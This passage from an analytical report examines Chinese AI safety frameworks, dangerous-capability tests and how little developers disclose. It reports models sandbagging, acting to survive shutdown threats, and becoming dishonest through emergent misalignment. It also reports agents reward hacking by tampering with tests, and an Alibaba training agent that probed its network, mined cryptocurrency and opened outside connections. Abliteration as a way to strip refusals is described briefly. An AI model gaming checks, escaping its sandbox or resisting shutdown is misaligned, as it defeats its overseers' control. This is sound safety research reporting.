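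Each pair of thresholds has a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which gives early warning that a model may be approaching it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the idea in detail, proposed only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous assurance and safety protocols for models above it. The framework defines each yellow line as a concrete threat scenario that could lead to the red-line outcome.

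To find out where a model stands, the developer considers three things together, usually shortened to E-T-C. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document from November 2026, define them as follows:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model operates, including its users, the regulations that apply and the oversight available.
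- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a malicious user, a flaw in the model's own aims or an operator's mistake.
- The enabling capability (C) is the ability that makes the harm possible. The developer looks especially for bottleneck abilities, whose presence or absence decides whether the harm can happen at all.

A model that can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure has the same ability on a company's servers, where staff can check who is asking, as on a stranger's computer. But the environment and the possible threat sources differ, so the developer could reasonably reach different conclusions about the risk in each case.

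The developer then assigns the model to a zone. A green-zone model is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

The laboratory and Concordia AI released a second edition of the framework in July 2026. Its measures for the yellow zone include checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs through the developer's interface, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. Governance relies on risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility inside the company.

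Assigning a model to a zone based on its test results depends heavily on judgement. A test can measure how many hacking problems a model solves, but a red line describes a real-world outcome, and a yellow line describes a scenario involving people and circumstances. Somebody has to decide how many solved problems would make the scenario realistic, and a company applying the framework to its own model would presumably decide that itself.

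### The tests of July 2025

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's first use of the framework. The researchers finished testing 18 models on 10 July 2025 and released a revised text on 26 July, the conference's opening day. Eight of the models were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek, including the May 2025 version of R1. The other ten were four of Meta's Llama models, two models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one each from Google and Mistral. Weights were available for 13 of the 18, including all eight Chinese models.

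The researchers concluded that all recent frontier models were in the green or yellow zone and that none had crossed a red line. "All" is too strong, because they left out many models, and the only OpenAI reasoning model they tested was o4-mini, a small one.

The report's summary table gives each test a rating from 1 to 6. Ratings of 1 and 2 are in the green zone, 3 and 4 in the yellow, and 5 and 6 in the red.

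| Area | What the researchers tested | Rating | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges; attacking a system autonomously | 2; 2 | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Troubleshooting biological procedures; hazardous biological knowledge; hazardous chemical knowledge | 2; 3; 3 | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing opinions through dialogue | 3 | Most models in the yellow zone |
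| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance | 2; 3 | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate | 1 | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines | 4 | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | None | No zone |

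Self-replication has the highest rating even though most models stayed in the green zone, so the ratings seem to reflect the riskiest models rather than the typical one. That is sensible for a warning system, since one model that can copy itself is enough to cause trouble, but it means a reader can't use a rating to judge any particular model.

The biological finding is the least definite. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed threat modelling and testing before making further claims. The hazardous-knowledge tests also measure a model's hazardous knowledge and its refusal rate together. The knowledge matters more for an open-weight model, because a developer could improve refusals without removing any of it, and someone who downloaded the weights could then train the refusals away.

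The low rating for uncontrolled AI research comes from a test of whether a model hides its real aims from its developers, not of how well it can carry out AI research. A model could therefore get the best possible rating and still be very good at building its successor. The laboratory acknowledged the difference in its next report, where it called the same test an evaluation of deceptive alignment.

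The researchers did not assign collusion a zone because they judged that its risk cannot be assessed from a model's capabilities alone. Collusion is a systemic risk under the framework, while the other six areas fall under misuse or loss of control. The report has no tests for accidents, the framework's fourth kind of risk.

Newer models had gradually worse safety scores than older ones on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. No model had yet crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

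### Cyber offence, from threat to zone

Cyber offence is an example of how the laboratory goes from identifying a threat to assigning a risk zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the February 2026 update (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two ways a model could make attacks worse. It could help a human attacker, so that less skilled people can do more damage, or it could carry out an entire attack by itself, which would let one person run many attacks at once.

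The researchers tested for the first danger with capture-the-flag challenges, a common exercise in computer security. The model has to get into a server and find a particular piece of text, the "flag". The challenges came from an existing set called CyBench and test separate skills, such as breaking into websites, working out how a program functions and cryptography. The models worked on them in an isolated computing environment. A model that can do these tasks could help an attacker at several stages, although a good score doesn't prove that it could combine the skills.

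For the second danger, the researchers used more realistic environments, in which a model had to find a weakness and produce a working exploit without human help. This let them see how the model adapted to complex or defended environments. By February 2026 their benchmark, PACEbench, had 32 environments in four kinds of scenario, and the update had added 17. If each addition was a separate environment, the earlier version had 15.

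Models with better general reasoning did better at the capture-the-flag challenges. They quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of how a program worked. They usually succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own errors. This weakness is significant because a real intruder has to keep trying after a failure.

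In July 2025 the laboratory rated both kinds of cyber test at 2, the top of the green zone, and found no model over the yellow line. In E-T-C terms, the models had part of the enabling capability but lacked the persistence to carry out a whole attack. On cyber risk alone, a developer following the framework could therefore deploy any of the 18 models routinely, but would have to keep monitoring them.

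Judging by the same report's general capability scores, this could change fairly soon. DeepSeek's R1 solved 98.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, as did OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The smallest Llama model solved 72.0%. On GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks that require tools, R1 scored 50.3%, o4-mini 61.2% and the small Llama model only 4.9%. The leading models were close to the maximum score on the programming test but could still improve a lot on long tasks. If cyber ability rises with reasoning, as the researchers found, a model that gets better at such tasks should also move towards the yellow line. Chinese and American models would probably approach it at about the same time.

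### Version 1.5, February 2026

The update covers five of the seven areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models available before the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, with two each from Alibaba and ByteDance and one each from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Tencent. Of the other five, two came from Google and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. DeepSeek is not on the list, although the text still includes it among the families tested, probably because the researchers reused wording from the first report.

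The new list covers Chinese AI much more broadly than the old one. It includes three open models of more than 200 billion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7. It also includes two Chinese models without public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, which outsiders can test only through interfaces the companies control.

To test persuasion, the researchers measured how far one model could shift another's stated opinion. Recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. Training models to resist persuasion reduced the shift by 62.36% in the best case, without harming their general abilities. Because the targets were models, the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how easily the same systems would persuade people.

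The laboratory added an experiment on emergent misalignment to its deception tests. Emergent misalignment occurs when flawed training data on one subject makes a model behave badly on others. A few per cent of bad data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas, and reducing the share of bad data made them only slightly more honest. Anyone who trains an open model on their own data could therefore accidentally make it dishonest, and the original developer would have no way to find out.

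The laboratory tested whether models would replicate themselves when resources were limited or when they were repeatedly threatened with shutdown. It found that models could fail in dangerous ways, including by acting to ensure their own survival.

The section on AI research has changed the most. Besides the test for hidden aims, it now covers what the researchers call misevolution, where an agent becomes less safe as it builds up its own memory and tools. One form is reward hacking, in which a model raises its task score in a way its trainers did not intend. An agent may remember and reuse a shortcut that worked, or keep using an unsafe tool it created. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection, and both problems persisted at levels the researchers considered significant.

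The laboratory also observed OpenClaw, an agent program, taking part in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents. It found that contact with other agents there might not make a model less safe. This finding is tentative, and the result could be different a few months later as the agents and the community change.

For cyber offence, the researchers tested a method in which one team of models attacks a system and another repairs it, over repeated rounds. This made repairs succeed more often. The laboratory had an obvious reason to publish the finding, since it helps defenders close security holes more than it helps attackers exploit them.

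Version 1.5 is less clear than its predecessor about zones. The July 2025 summary table gave a rating for each test, while the 2026 table only describes the tests. Version 1.5 reports in its introduction that newer models are more persuasive and that some behaviour in self-replication tests was dangerous, but the introduction doesn't place any model in a zone. Readers have to work out from the detailed results whether the best Chinese models of 2026 have crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

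### Z.ai's part in the companion document

The framework's recommendations suited closed models much better than the open ones that Chinese companies mostly release. Most of the 18 models in the first report were in the yellow zone for persuasion, where developers are supposed to control deployment. DeepSeek and Alibaba could no longer do that for their tested models because the weights were already public.

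Tse and colleagues wrote the companion document to deal with this problem. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and the other three for Z.ai. It takes its red and yellow lines from the second edition of the framework and changes what a developer should do after evaluating a model:

| Zone | Framework of July 2025 | Open-weight companion of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, if likely modified versions would also be acceptable |
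| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting on the developer's servers while it evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already out, rely on measures by others |

An open model should also reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Developers have to judge it by what a well-resourced person could do with it after removing its safeguards, not by how it behaves at release. Tse and colleagues therefore call for worst-case tests in which developers try to break their own models' safeguards. They also add society's ability to withstand harm as a fourth consideration to E-T-C. A country with good cyber defences could tolerate a more capable release than one without them.

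This last addition makes the thresholds harder to check. The same model could be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another, but once its weights are public, people in both countries can download it. The companion recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration, which gives a company wide discretion to reach the answer it prefers.

The companion also recommends that developers measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. A model well below the frontier needs only simplified evaluation, while one that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit. This is reasonable for a single model, but it favours companies slightly behind the leaders, because each can point to someone else's model that already does the same thing. Tse and colleagues recognise part of the problem, which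 is that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review the total periodically.

Z.ai's role is the best evidence that a commercial developer has taken up the laboratory's framework. The company has accepted the red and yellow lines as the right starting point for open models and helped adapt them. It has also put its name to the companion's advice on disclosure, which recommends releasing a model with evaluation data and detailed documents that state how the developer monitors the model's internal reasoning and what risk remains.

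But Z.ai has not promised to follow the advice. The companion addresses developers generally and does not place any GLM model in a zone. It does describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through its own interface, and it released the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. The companion recommends this kind of release for the yellow zone. Z.ai cited the danger of misuse as its reason for releasing the model in stages, so it evidently thought the model needed more than routine precautions. The companion does not report what the security partners found.

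The companion document comes close to what Zhipu promised in Seoul, but it appeared about 21 months after the deadline. It has thresholds, an explanation of how to set them and a rule for stopping a release. It lacks a commitment by Z.ai to apply them to its own models, which the company could make in one sentence. Without that commitment, readers can use the document to criticise a future GLM release but cannot accuse the company of breaking its own policy.

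Other claims of adoption are weaker. A Tsinghua University web page that lists the first test report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any. The page doesn't claim that any company has adopted the framework.

### Testing other people's models

The reports give dangerous-capability results but disclose nothing about the laboratory's own models, none of which appears in either list of tested models. SafeWork-R1 was an obvious candidate for version 1.5, since the laboratory had presented it six months before the testing ended and claimed that its training made it safer. Without those results, readers cannot compare it with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models on the same tests.

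The test reports aren't disclosures by DeepSeek or Alibaba either, and they aren't evidence of the companies' openness, because someone else downloaded and tested the models. DeepSeek's updated R1 had also been public for about two months when the first report appeared.

The laboratory identifies the Chinese models it tested by developer and exact version, and treats them the same as American ones. The project website has a table and charts of model results with version 1.5. In the abstract and introduction, though, the researchers describe poor results by group, such as "several reasoning models", and don't single out any company. This may be tact towards Chinese developers, but American ones benefit too. The companion does name a model, using DeepSeek's R1 to illustrate how stronger reasoning can make misuse more practical when a model is still open to jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get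 round its safeguards. Z.ai, a competitor of DeepSeek, put its name to that passage.

Version 1.5 has no chapter on biological and chemical risks, though the first report had one of about 15 pages, only slightly shorter than its chapter on cyber offence. The chapter is missing even though the first report said more work was needed on the subject and the new list of models includes several stronger open ones. Liu and colleagues give four reasons for updating the report, including more capable models, the spread of agents and the growing use of open models, but none explains why they left biology and chemistry out. They may not have had time, or they may have run tests and kept the results back. Withholding the details would be defensible, but publishing a rating like the one in the first report would carry little risk.

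The laboratory withheld less about cyber offence. Version 1.5 sums up the capture-the-flag tests in a paragraph without any model's score, but describes the autonomous attacks at greater length. The laboratory also has a toolkit called DeepSafe on GitHub, with more than 25 sets of test data, including benchmarks that it used in its framework tests. Outsiders can therefore repeat some of the work on the same open models.

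The laboratory is not a regulator and its framework is a guideline, so companies are free to ignore both the framework and a yellow rating. By June 2026, almost a year after the laboratory tested their models, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not adopted frameworks of their own. Foreign users cannot learn from the laboratory's work whether Alibaba would ever stop a release because of a biological risk.

The reports are better evidence of which subjects can be published. Shanghai AI Laboratory published English-language results on cyberattack, deception and self-replication for named Chinese models, then did so again seven months later with models from more companies. It has also published a qualified warning about biology and chemistry. These publications make it harder for a company to defend its silence by saying it believed these subjects were forbidden, although a state-backed publisher may find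 it easier to get clearance under secrecy law.

The precedent is stronger for cyber offence than for biology, where the laboratory has not updated its findings since 2025. It also concerns models already on the market, not a company's tests of an unreleased model or its record of an agent misbehaving during training. A Chinese company could still run DeepSafe on its next open model and publish the scores on launch day.

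## Safety results in Chinese companies' model reports

In an October 2026 count, SemiAnalysis found a model-specific safety result for 31 of 857 Chinese releases. Nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis could find no safety disclosure for 813.

The sample contains 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, according to Arab 48. SemiAnalysis recorded when each model became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards (short documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports for safety results. SemiAnalysis cautions that a failure to find results applies only to the documents it examined. The count might therefore omit results that companies put in conference papers or social media posts.

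Safety results appeared late more often than on time. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that 16 models had no published safety result until after release. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. With a median delay, people could have been downloading and modifying an open model for six weeks before they saw any safety result for it.

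The published figures don't quite add up. Nine and 16 make 25, so six of the 31 results have no stated date. Even if all six were published on launch day, the launch-day total would rise only to 15 releases, or 1.8%. Another 13 of the 857 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813. The Indian Express says the 813 had no safety disclosure, while SecurityLab says they had no public test results. If SecurityLab were right, the 31 and the 813 should add up to 857. The 13 may instead be releases for which a company made only a general claim about safety, which SemiAnalysis did not count as a result. In that case, companies rarely made even a general claim in their release documents.

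SecurityLab also reports that four of the nine launch-day disclosures dealt with the model's behaviour and three with its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. If secrecy rules were keeping companies away from sensitive subjects, behavioural results should outnumber dangerous-capability results by much more than this, though nine disclosures are too few to establish much.

### How the counting rule affects the share

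The nine companies released an average of about 95 models each in less than six years. Many of these must be different sizes or versions of other models, and SemiAnalysis does not count a main model's result for its variants.

Take two hypothetical companies. Company A releases a model family in ten sizes and publishes a jailbreak test of only the largest. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, it has one result for ten releases and scores 10%. Company B releases a single model, publishes the same test and scores 100%, although both companies have disclosed the same amount about their best model. If Company A withdrew its nine smaller sizes before launch, its score would rise to 100% without any further testing.

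The rule makes more sense for refusal tests than for tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers may train smaller versions of a model differently, so a refusal score for the largest is a poor guide to the smallest. Dangerous capabilities usually increase with size, so if the largest model can't give real help with a biological weapon, the smaller ones probably can't either. A company could sensibly test only its largest model for this, but SemiAnalysis would still record nine of the ten releases as having no result.

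Z.ai published two hacking scores for GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, the main model's scores do not count for Flash. Users of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, had already been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha. Until Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own, they could not have looked up its safety results because they did not know who had made it.

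Even so, variants cannot account for most of the missing results. The table recalculates the share under assumptions that favour the companies:

| Counting rule | Releases with a result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's rule | 31 of 857 | 3.6% |
| Leave out the research models, assuming none of them had a result | 31 of 741 | 4.2% |
| Do the same, and count the 13 unexplained releases as product models with results | 44 of 741 | 5.9% |
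| Credit each of the 31 results to ten different releases | 310 of 857 | 36.2% |

Even if each result applied to ten releases, which is an arbitrary and probably generous assumption, almost two-thirds of the sample would have no result. To cover half the sample, each result would have to apply to about 14 releases.

The long period might also distort the count, since publishing dangerous-capability tests was not yet common practice in 2021. SecurityLab gives a separate figure for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and became common only around the beginning of 2025. No published result existed for 93% of them. This is slightly better than the sample as a whole, although SecurityLab presents it as the most noticeable gap. Companies may have improved a little, but the low total is not mainly due to old models.

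SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued safety documents for some of their major launches. A fair comparison would also have to include their smaller and less prominent models, which would probably put their share well below 100%. The 3.6% therefore shows that Chinese companies publish little, but not how far they are behind American ones.

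### What Z.ai published about GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came closer than any other Chinese model to having a launch-day evaluation of dangerous capabilities, according to SecurityLab. Z.ai announced the model in a blog post on 14 August 2026 and soon afterwards posted about its safety on X. China blocks X, so Z.ai was evidently addressing foreign readers.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai was sharing more than before about how it assessed risks. The institute's reviewers still thought that companies neglected important kinds of risk in their disclosures and did not adequately test whether evaluation results would hold in the real world.

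*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, in the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), describes GLM-5.3's hacking results. The model had the highest score on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds weaknesses in software and confirms that they are real. On two other benchmarks, which measure how well a model can exploit such weaknesses, GLM-5.3 did much better than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but remained well behind Anthropic's Mythos.

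The difference matters because finding a weakness helps both defenders and attackers, whereas a working exploit is more directly useful for an attack. The headline of Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares the model with American AI, and that comparison fits the CyberGym result better than the other two. Z.ai took the danger seriously enough to announce that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

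Z.ai also says that GLM-5.3 has identified nearly 2,500 real vulnerabilities, and it keeps a public ledger of their disclosure status. Outsiders can check this claim more easily than most, because maintainers of the affected software can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. But the ledger is evidence of what the model can do, not of how well Z.ai prevents misuse.

A high score for finding vulnerabilities is also good advertising, because software companies want models that find bugs. Z.ai, for example, launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan submitted code. A score for help with biological weapons would attract few customers. This difference could lead companies to publish more results on cyber than on biology even if no law restricted them. Z.ai still deserves some credit for publishing the two benchmarks on which its model trailed Mythos.

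Foreign users most need the results on safeguards. On its own servers, Z.ai runs a classifier outside the model and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, to help detect and stop harmful cyber activity. People who download the weights get neither, so for them Z.ai relies on what it calls "deep safety alignment", additional training meant to make the model refuse abuse while still helping with legitimate tasks such as cyber defence.

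Z.ai admits that once weights are public "no developer can guarantee control over every downstream modification or use". Inferential Gap gives the example of abliteration, a fairly cheap technique that finds the patterns inside a model associated with refusal and suppresses them. This can disable much of the model's refusal behaviour without retraining. A developer can prepare by abliterating its own model before release and testing what it will then do. Z.ai did not say whether its evaluation would include this step.

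An evaluation that doesn't test the model with its refusals removed would leave out the most likely kind of serious attacker, because someone planning a cyberattack with an open model has strong reason to remove them first. A useful disclosure would give the model's scores on harmful cyber tasks before and after this modification, and the amount of computing the modification took.

### The two weeks before the weights

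According to Inferential Gap, Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding products access to GLM-5.3 on the day it announced the model, before the selected outside security partners had evaluated it. Z.ai could monitor its subscribers and cut them off, so this early access was less risky than an immediate release of the weights.

Inferential Gap criticises Z.ai's blog post for indicating a release date for the weights two weeks after launch, although the company's posts on X gave no date. A test is much less useful if the release will go ahead on schedule whatever the result. The newsletter prefers the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, which says that its release stages do not automatically end with publishing the weights. Under that approach, a bad test result could delay publication indefinitely or keep the weights private.

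Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after making the model available on its own services. Z.ai's planned delay was similar, at 14 days, but according to Inferential Gap, Z.ai is the first Chinese developer known to have explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns. A company may also hold back weights for commercial reasons, such as earning money from its own service first. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a delay unless the company explains it and, preferably, publishes the tests it ran in the meantime.

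*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The American companies can keep the requirement for as long as they like, but Z.ai gave up that option when it promised to release the weights. It cannot reverse a release, so it has to justify the decision with its published tests.

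Z.ai's interest in safety appears to go beyond a single launch. In an internal letter of 11 July 2026, its co-founder Tang Jie announced a plan to spend on the order of ten billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) on mechanistic interpretability, research into how a model's internal workings produce its answers. He told staff that more powerful models needed stronger safety constraints. The letter followed a turbulent week for Z.ai's shares and came around the time of a share sale that raised about $4 billion, so Tang also had reason to reassure investors.

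The newsletter Inferential Gap argues that growing evidence of dangerous capabilities, including misbehaviour by Z.ai's own coding agents, has probably made the company more worried about its legal and reputational risks. It adds that Z.ai has had more money for safety work since it went public in January 2026. Both are plausible reasons for Z.ai to test more, but weaker reasons for it to publish the results. The newsletter proposes to judge Z.ai partly by how much it discloses about its safety evaluations when it releases the weights.

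In October 2026, after SemiAnalysis's cut-off date, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence in Kimi and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Both steps could reduce risk, but the new department does not in itself provide test results, and outsiders would need to see how often the restriction on hacking works before they could treat it as useful evidence.

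### DeepSeek's unflattering jailbreak result

DeepSeek has published at least one unfavorable safety result. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, which focuses on R1, DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed) up to three times as high as that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

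The practical meaning of this ratio depends on the underlying failure rates. For example, a model that fails three times as often as a rival could still resist most attacks if the rates are 3% and 1%, but hardly any if they are 90% and 30%. "Up to" also means the gap was smaller for some rivals. Still, the result is specific to the model, and a company that wanted to publish only good news would have left it out.

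DeepSeek says it has dealt with the problem through a "risk control system". The China Media Project assumes this system was running on DeepSeek's website when its staff tried jailbreaks there, and they were not impressed by the protection. A system that DeepSeek runs on its own service does not protect people who use the downloaded weights elsewhere. For them, the jailbreak rate of the model alone is what matters, just as the refusals trained into GLM-5.3 matter more to downloaders than Z.ai's monitors. If a company publishes jailbreak rates with and without its external protections, users of its service and downloaders can each find the figure that applies to them.

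DeepSeek's general document on its models also acknowledges that they may produce false information and that the company cannot guarantee to prevent this entirely, Arab 48 reports. This would be true of any current language model, so unlike the jailbreak rate, it doesn't help users judge whether one DeepSeek model is safer than another.

R1 also went through peer review, which is unusual for a commercial language model. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a paper on it that September. Referees can ask for safety tests that a company would not otherwise have published, and a company that wants the prestige of a leading journal has a strong incentive to comply. But DeepSeek could also have run more tests on its own initiative in the eight months after the release, so new safety material in the paper would not by itself show that the referees had asked for it.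 The referees' comments on the submitted manuscript would be much better evidence.

Peer review is also slow compared with model releases. Any safety result that first appeared in the journal came out eight months after R1 became available to download. A short table of scores on launch day would be more useful for deciding about release than a thorough supplement in September.

### Untested or unpublished

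A company whose technical report contains no biological results may not have run the tests, or it may have run them and withheld the results. Chinese secrecy or export rules could explain why a company withheld results, but they could not easily explain why it did no testing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of what companies have disclosed, keeps this distinction and uses the phrase "Not Mentioned" in some entries. One entry lists four benchmarks for biological and chemical knowledge and notes that the company gave numerical results. The benchmarks include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and VCT, which tests whether a model can solve practical problems in virology. A company can publish its scores on such benchmarks without printing any dangerous questions or answers.

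Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies do less testing before release. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis in a newsletter about AI models, estimates that Z.ai probably takes days to release a model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. According to the analysis, Chinese developers use the time that American ones spend on pre-release testing to raise their benchmark scores. It adds that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI probably works more like the Chinese companies.

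This is an outsider's inference, but the GLM-5.3 launch is consistent with it, since Z.ai was still testing the model's safety training when subscribers began using it. A developer can run automated tests of refusals or toxicity in a few days, but specialists would probably need longer to examine whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, as would testers trying a long series of attacks on its safeguards. A tight schedule could therefore explain missing dangerous-capability results better than missing refusal scores.

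The late results in SemiAnalysis's count have more than one possible explanation. A company that published a result 42 days after launch may have tested the model only after releasing it, or it may have finished testing before launch and taken six weeks to write the technical report. Companies could easily show which happened by including test dates in their reports.

Chinese developers may also see little reason to test for risks that no regulator asks about. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that they generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. The authorities focus on information security and model outputs. Such a company would have many results on forbidden content and few on cyberattacks, biological risks or loss of control. It might not publish even the content results, because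 it can satisfy a regulator without persuading foreign users.

Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power can make Chinese AI less safe, because companies have fewer resources left for testing. They had an interest in saying so, since export controls and American trade blacklists were the main grievances at the conference. The goodwill gesture that participants requested most often was the removal of Chinese companies from a blacklist.

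The argument is somewhat plausible for tests in which an agent works through long hacking tasks many times, since these can use a lot of computing power. It is much weaker for a refusal test, which needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. A shortage of computing power also cannot explain why a company would withhold a finished result.

DeepSeek may be testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release without telling the outside world. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, attributes this claim to an anonymous source. The claim is compatible with DeepSeek's general statement that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but that statement does not specifically mention dangerous capabilities. Because the source is anonymous, it is also hard to judge how they would know.

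A contributor to the LessWrong discussion puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind below one in five. This is a personal judgement about the quality of the tests as well as their existence. DeepSeek could be asking its models a few hundred multiple-choice questions about biology. The anonymous source would then be right, and the contributor's doubts would also be justified. The contributor objects to the lack of transparency even if the tests are excellent.

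A foreign user cannot learn anything about a particular DeepSeek model from the source's claim or the contributor's doubt. DeepSeek could change this by naming each test, the model version tested and the date, and by giving a score or a broad conclusion. If it has already run the tests, it would only need to add a page to its next technical report.

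## Agent misbehaviour that companies reported from training

Chinese companies have described some of their models' worst behaviour in engineering papers on how to train agents. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and using other software. The developer sets the agent a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and rewards it if the result passes an automatic check. This method, called reinforcement learning, makes the behaviour that earned the reward more likely.

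The checks used to score an agent in training only approximate what the developer wants. Rogero (2026) gives the example of software tests in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The tests are meant to show that code works, but an agent can pass them by copying someone else's published fix. This is called reward hacking, and Rogero warns that an agent that gets away with it in training becomes more likely to do it again.

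Engineers write about reward hacking because it spoils their results. Alibaba's Qwen team measured it in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs. At first the team's model solved 28.57% of the tasks by cheating and 40.22% without cheating. After the team filtered out badly specified training tasks and monitored how the agent reached its answers, the first figure fell to 0.56% and the second rose to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of the same tasks, the total fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so an engineer who looked only at the total would have thought the safeguards had made the model worse.

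Mistakes of this kind are expensive. Xiaomi, a phone and electronics maker that also develops AI, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest recent model. Engineers elsewhere want to know how to avoid wasting such sums, and a company that wants credit for a solution has to describe the problem. Companies have no similar incentive to publish a safety section, because an unflattering result may put customers off.

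The same motive limits what these papers cover. Engineers have much more reason to report misbehaviour that corrupts a score or breaks a machine than misbehaviour that harms somebody else without affecting the agent's training.

### Alibaba's two accounts

The Qwen team also reviewed how an internal model behaved on its training tasks, of which it solved 59.99%:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Success rate in those runs |
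|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the solution to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing the solution with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Interfering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Interfering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |

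The team treats these behaviours as opportunities for reward hacking, so not every case was cheating. For example, a programmer may have honest reasons to read a project's history. Only runs in which the agent looked for an existing solution succeeded more often than average. Runs in which it interfered with the tests were more likely to fail, perhaps because agents do this when they are stuck.

The Qwen team had already removed later fixes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It found these steps insufficient because a more capable agent can find shortcuts that its developers didn't anticipate. The team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect measure and concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve.

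Another Alibaba technical report, quoted by the forum user throw0101d, describes severe alerts that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised about the researchers' training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in from outside, but later attributed it to their agent. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine.

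At least one LessWrong reader was not convinced by Alibaba's account. In a comment on *sfv's shortform*, the reader suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package, because such a connection would be far more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud. If so, Alibaba attributed an attacker's actions to its model. Logs tracing the connection to the agent's own commands would settle the question.

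The passage comes from a section on choosing training data for safety, which suggests that Alibaba's response included training the model on safer examples. Few people seem to have noticed the passage until Alexander Long posted it on X on 6 March 2026. The post quickly drew more than 1.1 million views, according to *Alibaba's AI Model Spontaneously Started Cryptomining and Hacking During Training*. A company can therefore disclose a serious incident publicly without most outsiders learning of it.

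### DeepSeek's damaged systems

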